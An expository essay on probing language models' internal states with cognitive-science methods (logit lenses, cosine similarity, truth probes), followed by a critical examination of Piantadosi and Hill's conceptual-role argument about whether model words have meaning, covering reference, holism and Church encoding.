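# Studying the internal states of language models with the methods of cognitive science

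## Internal states in language models and in people

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating that operation. To get from the text to the probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states. What these numbers represent is not chosen by engineers but develops during training. Psychologists have a similar problem with people. They try to work out how a person represents the world from what the person does and, with a scanner, a little of what the brain does. Researchers now apply methods from the study of minds and brains to the internal states of language models, and some also use the models to study people.

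### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments. Tokens need not match the meaningful parts of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Similar numbers can also be split differently. GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) think this explains much of why such models could struggle with longer sums.

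The model then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that it learned in training. The length of the list depends on the model. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral, describes a family of models. The version with 8 billion parameters has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, 4,096 numbers in each vector, and 34 layers.

A layer is one round of revision. Before the first layer, the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about baseball or caves. Each layer then changes it in two steps. The first, attention, mixes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose whatever in it had to do with animals. (If "baseball" comes only afterwards, the vector for "bat" cannot reflect it, because attention never reaches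 forward.) In the second step a small feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Both steps add something to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum, as Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write out. In slightly simplified notation:

hᵢ(ℓ+1) = hᵢ(ℓ) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here hᵢ(ℓ), called the hidden state or internal state, is the vector at position i as it enters layer ℓ. The update from attention is aᵢ(ℓ), and the update from the feed-forward network is mᵢ(ℓ).

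After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write more than one token, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

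The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text, not only at the end. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who found this point confusing.

Training consists of a very large number of such predictions. Given "The cat is on the", the model might favour "mat". The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the model computes new hidden states for each text.

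### One sentence, layer by layer

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, ran the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" through the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3. The phrase has eleven tokens because "Eiffel" is split into three ("E", "iff", "el"). Each token position has 35 states, one before the first layer and one after each of the 34 layers, so the phrase produces 385 vectors containing nearly 1.6 million numbers.

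To make some sense of them, He and colleagues used a technique by the name of the logit lens. It takes a state from the middle of the model, applies the scoring step that normally comes only at the end, and gives the token that would win if processing stopped there. These are the winners at three of the eleven positions:

| Layer | After "The Eiffel Tower" | After "… is located in" | After "… the city of" |
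| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | conv | terms | sorts |
| 5 | Cartney | vicinity | Arias |
| 10 | polic | outside | Alles |
| 20 | iconic | city | city |
| 24 | iconic | Paris | city |
| 25 | iconic | Paris | Paris |
| 30 | symbol | Paris | Paris |
| 34 (last) | is | Paris | Paris |

At the last position, the readings are mostly noise for the first half of the model. "City" scores highest from layer 19 to layer 24, and "Paris" from layer 25 onwards, except at layer 32. He and his colleagues also broke the winning scores down into components that many vocabulary entries share. A component for cities in general supported "city", while components for France and for major cities supported "Paris" from layer 25.

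The column for "Tower" is perhaps more instructive. The model correctly predicts "is" there, but several layers earlier the lens gives "iconic". That word appears in neither the text nor the output, so someone who saw only the output would not know it was there.

The logit lens is imprecise, though. A token that ranks first at one layer may be gone a few layers later, and, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, information that the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked token. The lens also assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, so gibberish in the early rows doesn't mean that the early states are empty. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, corrects for this with a "Jacobian lens", which estimates from a thousand sample texts how a change in a middle state typically affects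 later output. The Jacobian lens finds meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens does, but roughly the first third of the model remains largely unreadable.

A drawback of the correction is that the word a lens gives depends partly on how the lens was built. He and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same states in Ministral. At one layer the two lenses disagreed about the top token for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts.

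### Cosine similarity and probes

Much research on internal states avoids translating them into words and asks instead how similar they are to one another. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of a. Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose that the vector for "age" is (3, 4), the one for "epoch" (4, 3) and the one for "coffee" (4, −3). All three have length 5. For "age" and "epoch" the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, and 24/25 gives a similarity of 0.96. For "age" and "coffee" they add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0: the two vectors stand at a right angle. The maximum is 1, for vectors that point the same way, and the minimum is −1, for opposite ones.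 Length makes no difference, since (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4). With 4,096 entries the formula is the same.

Researchers use probes to answer a narrower question, whether a particular piece of information can be recovered from the states. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained for this purpose. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that Lennart Bürger and two co-authors built in 2024 to tell true statements from false ones. Bürger's team fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded its internal states. They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the sum is above a threshold. With states from layer 12, and after some preprocessing, it classified 94% of the test statements correctly. States from the middle of the model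 worked better than later ones.

Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model has determined whether a statement is true by its middle layers, and that if it then gives a false answer, something in the later layers causes the error. This conclusion goes beyond their result. The 94% means that the states contain something that correlates with truth, at least for clear-cut statements like those in the test, and that a weighted sum can pick it out. Finding out whether the later layers use it requires changing the state and observing the output.

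### Mental representations

Cognitive scientists use the word "representation" for something in the mind that stands for something else and that we use in thinking, such as a belief about where the keys are or a sense of how big a number is. The idea became central in the second half of the twentieth century, when the founders of cognitive science rejected the behaviourists' reliance on observable behaviour alone and began to treat the mind as a system that processes information. Researchers infer mental representations, rather than observing them directly, because such representations would explain what people do.

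Response times are one source of evidence. People take longer to say which of 5 and 6 is larger than which of 2 and 9 is. This difference is easier to explain if they represent numbers as places along something like a line, where neighbours are easy to confuse, than if they look up the answer in a mental list. Psychologists therefore speak of a "mental number line". The inference is indirect, because a difference in response times need not come from the mechanism the experimenter has in mind, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. For example, people might represent 5 and 6 perfectly sharply but be slow to decide which is larger.

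Choices and errors are also evidence of internal states. In a classic 1983 experiment, a child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it. Younger children tend to point to where the object is now. The usual interpretation is that children who point to the old place must be keeping track of the person's belief, which they know to be false.

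Brain recordings measure a person's internal states more directly, but still not very directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, divides the brain into small blocks. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a typical block measures 27 cubic millimetres, and its signal averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists train classifiers on the patterns across blocks to decode what a person is seeing or thinking about. They were doing this before researchers used essentially the same method, called probing, on language models.

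### What researchers can observe

Evidence about people's internal states is partial and noisy, while the evidence available about a language model's depends on who owns the model and what they have released. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) distinguish closed models, which turn input text into output text by a hidden procedure, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download along with the code to run them.

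Researchers have complete access to the internal states of an open-weight model. They can record all 1.6 million numbers the model computes for the Eiffel Tower phrase, change any of them and run the model again. They no longer need their own large computer to do this, because the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

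Researchers can read all of a language model's internal states but are still far from understanding them. Keller and Eisenmann describe an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain what each artificial neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. The explanations fitted well for a little over a thousand neurons and failed for the vast majority. The numbers in a hidden state are not labelled, so researchers have to infer what they represent, much as they do with brain activity, though with far better data.

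Psychologists assume that behaviour reveals something about the internal states behind it. Open models also let researchers check this assumption directly, which is impossible with people. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested it on eight models by comparing their choices in a word task with their hidden states. The choices alone recovered part of the pattern of similarities among the hidden states, but by no means all of it.

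Outsiders have much less access to closed models. Some of these models give probabilities for the text they produce, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that provides internal states. Even the text is hard to interpret, because the product changes over time and may include hidden instructions, filters or a web search besides the language model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and on one test of recognising prime numbers the scores of the two versions differed by as much as 60%. Developers can still study the internal states of their own closed models, as Anthropic's staff did when they used the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Research of this kind on the big commercial systems is therefore largely limited to the companies that sell them.

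In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning arises from a concept's relations to other concepts (its conceptual role). If so, researchers cannot determine what a model means by its words from its architecture, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist and neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Felix Hill worked at the AI company DeepMind. They released the paper in August 2022 and presented it later that year at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They call it a "short comment", and in it they make a philosophical argument, citing other people's experiments but reporting none of their own. They do not specify which layers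 to examine, how to measure the relations or how close a match with people would be close enough.

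## Piantadosi and Hill's argument for looking inside

Piantadosi and Hill were replying to a thought experiment about an octopus, which the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Bender and Koller used it to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything above the water, but it is extremely good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when one of the islanders asks how to build a coconut catapult. As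 Piantadosi and Hill describe the difficulty, the octopus's skill with "coconut" and other words would not help it pick out a coconut from other objects, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to.

The prediction about the catapult now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The question remains whether the octopus's messages mean anything or whether the islanders supply all of the meaning. Researchers who work on language processing split about evenly over a similar question in a 2022 survey, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026).

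Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Piantadosi and Hill mostly treat the octopus test as an argument about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, and discuss intentions separately and more briefly. So even if their argument about reference succeeded completely, it would leave part of Bender and Koller's case unanswered.

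### The argument

Piantadosi and Hill do not number their premises, but their argument has roughly this form:

1. Reference does not in general determine what a word or concept means.
2. Conceptual role largely does.
3. In a brain or a language model, these relations are relations among internal states.
4. A model's architecture, training data and training objective do not reveal how its internal states relate to each other.
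5. So anyone who wants to know what a model means by its words has to examine its internal states.

Piantadosi and Hill use examples to argue against reference as the basis of meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, but there is nothing to point at. There is no king of San Francisco, yet we can work out that he would live in the Presidio. The morning star and the evening star (the logician Gottlob Frege's example) are both Venus, but people once used both names without knowing this, so the names must have differed in something other than reference.

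Piantadosi and Hill's longest example is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, larger than a house, or a radio tag inside the envelope. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has thought of all these possibilities. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The concept therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

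Conceptual role theory extends this to concepts in general. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most of us can say very little about what mass ultimately is, but our thoughts about the equation still seem to mean something. Piantadosi and Hill also cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who argued in 1985 that people sort things by their theories of a subject and not simply by resemblance. The category "prime numbers or apples" sounds absurd until you learn that it lists things to talk about with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

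Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that reference matters, but they treat it as one aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others, much as colour is. They also concede that models capture human meanings imperfectly, and think that experience of perceiving and acting in a world like ours might bring models closest to human understanding. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but the word can still have meaning for it, just as "water" had meaning for people who had never heard of H₂O.

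### Reference

Frege drew a more cautious lesson from the example of Venus. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that he distinguished an expression's sense, the way it presents something, from its reference, the thing it presents. "The evening star is a planet" is true because of what Venus is, however we think of it. The example shows that meaning involves more than reference, but not that reference is unnecessary, and Piantadosi and Hill's concession suggests that they would agree.

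The postage stamp is less convincing than it first seems. Since nobody could have considered every possible stamp, they write, "reference cannot be what determines the concept". But a word may well apply to things that its users have never thought of. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but some other compound, XYZ. Before the discovery of chemistry, a person there and a person here could have had matching thoughts, related to each other in matching ways. Yet Putnam argued that "water" referred to XYZ in one person's mouth and to H₂O in the other's. This view, that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, goes by the name of semantic externalism. It has dominated the philosophy of language since the 1980s, according to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More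 Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

One of Piantadosi and Hill's stronger remarks is that having the right relationships between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a problem for this remark, because its two speakers have the same relationships between concepts but refer to different liquids when they say "water".

Their concession about reference is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If reference is an aspect of conceptual role, then role cannot consist only of relations among internal states, because reference relates a state to something outside. Conceptual role theorists have dealt with this in two ways. Gilbert Harman counted relations to the things that a person perceives and acts on as part of a role. Block kept roles inside the head and added reference as a separate factor. Piantadosi and Hill do not choose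 between the two, but on either view a full description of a model's internal states would not fully describe what those states mean.

### One network, many worlds

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that relations among representations can give them meaning, except in special cases. Researchers have used the word "grounding" for connecting a word to other words, to sensory representations, to a database, or to an understanding that two speakers share. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect representations to other representations. In their view, a system needs a connection to the thing represented, which a network of relations does not contain.

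Suppose all we know about three words is that the second lies between the first and the third, and closer to the first. The words could be "red", "orange" and "green", but they could also be "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday". A network of fifty thousand words would have far fewer interpretations that we would find natural. But as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, any collection with enough members can be given any structure if you are free to choose which relations count. So something besides the structure has to settle what the words are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words such as "and" and "or", which don't name anything, so their relations may be all there is to their meaning.

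*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles are "grounded in sensorimotor experience and normative practices", and that a model that reproduces the roles without the experience and practices has only a shadow of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a thought experiment that counts against the part about experience. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a neural network learns to predict how each recording continues. Its internal state for "dog" would be closely tied to the look and sound of dogs. But the network would represent those sights and sounds as vectors too, and it would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has. The recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, so the network might talk better. But if relations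 among representations cannot amount to reference, adding sensory representations won't change that.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models do refer to things in the world, but for a different reason. Text carries information about the world because people in contact with the world wrote it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because a chain of other people connects us to it. Representation also requires a standard by which a state can be wrong. They find one in training on human feedback, where people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. After this training, a false answer counts as a failure to do what the model's states are for, whereas before it was only a more or less likely string.

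Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that a model could already be so good that the feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after the feedback would be identical, yet only the second would refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is perhaps no more absurd than Putnam's planet, since any theory on which meaning depends partly on history will have such cases. The case does count against Piantadosi and Hill's conclusion, because if two models with the same internal states can differ in meaning, examining those states will not reveal the difference.

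### Intentions and borrowed words

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people, they think, would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her sentence is true on the other reading of "bat", because her intention determines which reading counts. Intentions also determine whom "she" refers to, and whether "There is something in the boot" is about a car (in British English) or footwear (in Canadian English). More generally, they argue, sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and only a speaker's intention, which may be implicit, can connect them to one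 set of conventions rather than another. Since language models have no such intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that their output is like an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence, and the reader supplies the meaning.

One of Piantadosi and Hill's reasons for denying that models have intentions rests on a mistake. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or sports equipment. This is true only before the first layer, after which attention lets the states for the two uses differ. Their other reasons are better. Initial training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and a set of vectors is open to many interpretations, which is the same difficulty Coelho Mollo and Millière raise.

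Hattiangadi and Schoubye's notion of an implicit intention is not very demanding. Sita implicitly intends to say that there is an animal in the window if a thought with that content explains why she says what she says. Her implicit beliefs about words are inner representations that correspond to the words and represent their meanings. Whether a language model has anything similar seems to depend on what its internal states represent and what they cause. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer no based on how models split up text, how they are trained and the partly random choice of each token, without examining any internal states. Piantadosi and Hill had taken the opposite view in 2022 on not much more evidence, considering it "probable" that large models carry out some implicit form of planning.

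Hattiangadi and Schoubye also challenge conceptual role theory using the word "and", where the theory should be strongest. According to the theory, to mean "and" is to follow certain rules: from A and B, infer "A and B"; from "A and B", infer A, and likewise B. A model might follow these rules, but an electronic AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, has the same structure and expresses no thought. Its ones and zeros may just be high and low voltages. So following the rules amounts to having the concept of conjunction only if A and B already express something true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's sentences don't.

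A conceptual role theorist can reply that the sentences also get their content from their roles, all of them together, as "force", "mass" and "acceleration" do, and that a single gate has no such network of relations around it. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a large enough network of relations is sufficient for content, which Coelho Mollo and Millière reject for nearly everything other than logical words.

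Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), defend the models without appealing to conceptual roles. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of their example, Lucy, who has never heard of Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him. She can do this because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. Language models also pick up their words from people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the models' training text consists of forms with a history of meaningful use, not bare forms. If they are right, the octopus does refer to coconuts.

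Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with a condition from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that to borrow a name, you have to intend to use it as the people you got it from do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They say that such an intention would have to be very slight, since many speakers could not describe it. They know of no clear argument that models lack it, but admit they have none that models have it.

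Lederman and Mahowald propose a weaker form of borrowing that doesn't require the model to intend anything. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences, but they argue that these can inherit meaning in a similar way, provided the model is sensitive to what makes its training text intelligible and reliably passes this on.

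All this supports Piantadosi and Hill's belief that the models' words have meaning more than it supports their reason for looking inside the models. Lucy refers to Peano because a chain of other speakers connects her use of the name to him. Her internal states include only one belief about him, which is false, and even a perfect brain scan would not show whom the name refers to.

### Similarity, inference and composition

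Even if conceptual role does determine meaning, it matters which relations make up a role. For most conceptual role theorists, a thought's role consists of what it follows from, what follows from it, and what it leads a person to do. Research on language models has often measured similarity instead. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture one-way inferences, such as the inference from being a dog to being an animal. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, so a system that learns from word use tends to put them close together, even though being hot rules out being cold.

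Piantadosi and Hill recognize that similarity is not enough for meaning. They cite the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman's view that a word's meaning is its effect on other mental states, and they say that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with TRUE and FALSE. They also propose Church encoding as a way for a network to learn such a symbol. But much of their evidence from internal states concerns "relational geometry", the pattern of distances between vectors. A conceptual role in the traditional sense would also include how one state leads to another. To study that, a researcher has to follow or change the model's processing as well as measure distances.

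Composition is a further difficulty. We understand "brown cow" because we understand "brown" and "cow". The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pointed out that roles don't seem to combine like this. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow", so the role of the phrase does not follow from the roles of its parts. If meanings combine and roles do not, then meanings are not roles. The usual reply is to count only some inferences as part of the meaning and the rest as beliefs about cows. But W. V. Quine had argued in 1951 that nobody could make that distinction without circular reasoning. It isn't obvious in the internal states of a language model either, because the state for "cow" after "brown" is a single list of numbers that can reflect both words and anything the model has learned about brown cows.

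A rival account holds that meanings consist of parts, not relations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large stock of patterns, or features, using only a few at a time. Many features have a recognisable subject, such as salt or roofs. Perhaps "king" means what it does because it consists of features like *royal* and *masculine*, and its distance from "queen" is only a consequence. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, takes this idea seriously but doubts it. You could print every English word, cut each printout into ten strips and rebuild many of the words by recombining strips, but no strip would be part of a meaning. Grindrod also looked up which features were active for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four contributed noticeably, and by far the strongest was for forms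 of the word "grow", which doesn't break the meaning of "growing" down very far. Some autoencoders have as many as 34 million features, many more than there are words in the vocabulary, so nothing forces them to find a small set of basic ingredients.

### Can two minds share a concept?

If "postage stamp" gets its meaning from "payment" and "letter", and they get theirs from other concepts, a change to one concept may affect all the others. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs and vocabulary, Fodor and Lepore concluded in *Holism* (1992) that on such a theory no two people ever mean the same thing by a word, which makes it hard to see how they communicate. Psychologists would also struggle to generalize about people who share a belief, because strictly speaking nobody would share one. The problem is worse for language models, because a model's network of relations surely differs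 from yours more than your neighbour's does.

To the reply that people only need to mean *similar* things, Fodor and Lepore objected that any two things are similar in some respect, so one has to say which respect matters. Paul Churchland, their main opponent, thought of concepts as positions in a space whose dimensions are the activity levels of neurons, so that similar concepts are close together. This works within one brain, but another brain has different neurons, and perhaps a different number of them, so its space has different dimensions and positions in the two spaces cannot be compared.

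The cognitive scientists Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way around this problem. In a 1998 paper, Churchland adopted their approach and declared the challenge answered. Laakso and Cottrell trained small neural networks to classify colours, varying the size of the networks and how the input encoded each colour. They then compared the distances between each network's internal states instead of the states' positions. Suppose that in one network the states for red and orange are 1 unit apart, those for red and green 4, and those for orange and green 3. In another network the distances are 2, 8 and 6. The two sets of distances are perfectly correlated, even if the states have different numbers of entries and no entry in one network corresponds to any entry in the other. Laakso and Cottrell found high correlations between networks with different input codes and different numbers of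 internal units. On this view, two systems have similar concepts if their concepts are arranged similarly.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, apply the same idea to words. They compare a word's nearest neighbours in one space with its nearest neighbours in another, because rotating a space changes every coordinate but not the neighbours. To see how far a change spreads, they built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,000 different ones. The model counts which words occur within ten words of each other. The closest words to "know" included "understand", "see", "think" and "feel". They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and recalculated the neighbours, and later turned to a more sophisticated model built from Wikipedia and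 a philosophy encyclopedia. Meanings shifted as the text grew, but words resisted change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently they were used. Fodor and Lepore were right that changes spread, but the changes may well be too small to hinder communication.

I don't think the challenge has been fully answered, because both methods rely on something the two systems already share. Laakso and Cottrell knew which states to compare across two networks because both networks had received the same colour, and Grindrod and colleagues can compare neighbours because the two spaces contain the same words.

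Matching the two networks relies on something outside them, either a shared stimulus or a shared vocabulary. This does no harm in practice, but it makes a theory of purely internal relations depend slightly on the outside world, which the theory was meant to avoid. How much similarity is enough also remains an open question.

### What architecture and training data reveal

Piantadosi and Hill write that it would not be possible to conclude "anything" about a system's meanings from its training data or architecture, because these "may not be informative" about how its internal states relate. The conclusion is stronger than the reason supports. The simplest program that Lederman and Mahowald discuss picks each word at random according to how common it is, and we can tell without examining its internal states that it has no relation between "stamp" and "letter". Training data can be informative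 too, since a model trained on text without any Finnish will not learn Finnish. Piantadosi and Hill themselves rely on the training data when they argue that text contains clues to human concepts because people with those concepts wrote it.

A weaker premise is easier to defend. A model's architecture, data and objective rule some things out and make others likely, but they seldom show which relations a large model has learned. Hattiangadi and Schoubye inadvertently support this premise when they note that transformers also process images, brain scans and protein sequences, because an architecture with so many uses is little evidence of what any one model represents. The premise is enough to reply to Bender and Koller, who infer from the kind of data a model receives that it cannot have learned meaning.

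### Success on tasks as evidence

Piantadosi and Hill say in their abstract that meaning can be determined "only by examination" of internal relations, but only some of their evidence comes from such examination. This includes studies of how models arrange colour words and of how well their states predict brain activity. When Piantadosi and Hill ask whether training on text can produce conceptual roles at all, which they call the key question, they answer with a "partial affirmative" based on "success on tasks". The models tell coherent stories, answer factual questions and solve quantitative problems, and all this requires the right relationships between concepts. One of the colour studies they cite also relied on a model's answers rather than its internal states. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes and asked it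 for the codes of other colours.

Block, from whom Piantadosi and Hill take the equation about force, also argued against trusting behaviour. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. It would talk as well as a person but have none of the relations between concepts that a person has. No real model could store that much, so a lookup table is not a serious explanation of what language models do. Task success is therefore evidence for some internal organisation, just as response times are evidence for a mental number line. If it is good evidence, Piantadosi and Hill are wrong that examining internal states is the only way to learn about meaning. If it is poor evidence, they had less reason in 2022 to think that the models had acquired conceptual roles.

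### If conceptual role theory is false

The recommendation to look inside does not depend entirely on the theory behind it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Whether a model uses the information is a question about its internal states, even though where the information came from is a matter of history. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about implicit intentions, researchers would have to look inside a model for thoughts that explain its words. Mandelkern and Linzen's theory gives the least support, because on their view a word can refer regardless of what its user believes. But that also makes reference a poor guide to competence. Lucy refers to Peano but knows nothing true about him, so anyone who wanted to know what she had understood would still have to study her.

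The real alternative is interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald discuss sympathetically. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They raise it because language models can invent names for new things, and these names cannot have inherited their reference from the training text. An interpretationist can say that the model intends the name to refer, since this explains what it writes, even if no particular internal state corresponds to the intention. Block's lookup machine would presumably have intentions too, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject the view. But if interpretationism is true, behaviour determines whether a model believes or intends something, and examining its internal states can only explain how it comes to behave that way.

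## How relations between concepts could be learned from text

A language model begins training with random parameters and receives only text. If its words get their meaning from relations between concepts, training has to produce the right relations. Piantadosi and Hill use two bodies of mathematics to argue that this is plausible. One shows how meaningless parts can combine into something that behaves like a concept. The other shows how an observer can sometimes reconstruct a complicated system from a very limited record of what it does.

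### Church encoding

In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church worked out how to do logic and arithmetic using only functions. In his notation, the lambda calculus, λx.x + 1 is the function that adds one to a number. The letter before the dot is the input, and the expression after it is the output. To apply a function you write the input after it, so (λx.x + 1) 7 gives 8. Functions with two inputs take them one at a time. For example, λx.λy.x takes x and returns a second function, which returns x whatever y is.

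Church encoding uses functions like these to imitate logic:

TRUE = λx.λy.x

FALSE = λx.λy.y

AND = λp.λq.p q FALSE

Given two things, TRUE returns the first and FALSE returns the second. Neither has anything to do with truth. AND takes two inputs, p and q, and makes p choose between q and FALSE. Here are two calculations in full:

| Step | AND TRUE FALSE | AND TRUE TRUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write out AND | (λp.λq.p q FALSE) TRUE FALSE | (λp.λq.p q FALSE) TRUE TRUE |
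| Put TRUE for p | (λq.TRUE q FALSE) FALSE | (λq.TRUE q FALSE) TRUE |
| Put the other input for q | TRUE FALSE FALSE | TRUE TRUE FALSE |
| Write out the first TRUE | (λx.λy.x) FALSE FALSE | (λx.λy.x) TRUE FALSE |
| Put the next item for x | (λy.FALSE) FALSE | (λy.TRUE) FALSE |
| Ignore y | FALSE | TRUE |

If p is FALSE, it returns the second item, which is FALSE, so the answer is FALSE whatever q is. The functions therefore interact just as the truth values do, although none of them contains a rule of logic. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that training similarly adjusts a neural network's parameters until its internal states interact as the concepts in some domain do.

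### Learning an encoding from a few facts

Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, showed that a program can find such encodings by itself. His program, Churiso (pronounced like the sausage), builds everything out of two functions, K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first, exactly as TRUE does above. S takes three:

S x y z → (x z) (y z)

Together, S and K can express any computation. The user gives Churiso facts such as "the successor of winter is spring" and "the successor of spring is summer." "Winter" and "successor" are arbitrary labels here. The program tries combinations of S and K for each label until it finds a set that makes all the facts true.

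There are usually many such sets, so the program needs a way to choose among them. Piantadosi proposes halving a candidate's prior probability for every symbol in it and every step it takes to run. This favours simple encodings and lets the search abandon a calculation that might never end. In practice, Churiso keeps the fastest encoding it finds.

Given four facts about the seasons, the program finds a successor function that cycles. Given the order of the numbers from one to four, it finds a successor function that never returns to an earlier value, and so continues to five, six and beyond. In the counting system "one, two, many", found in many languages, the successor of "many" is "many". The meaning of "successor" thus depends on the other facts in the set, as conceptual role theory predicts.

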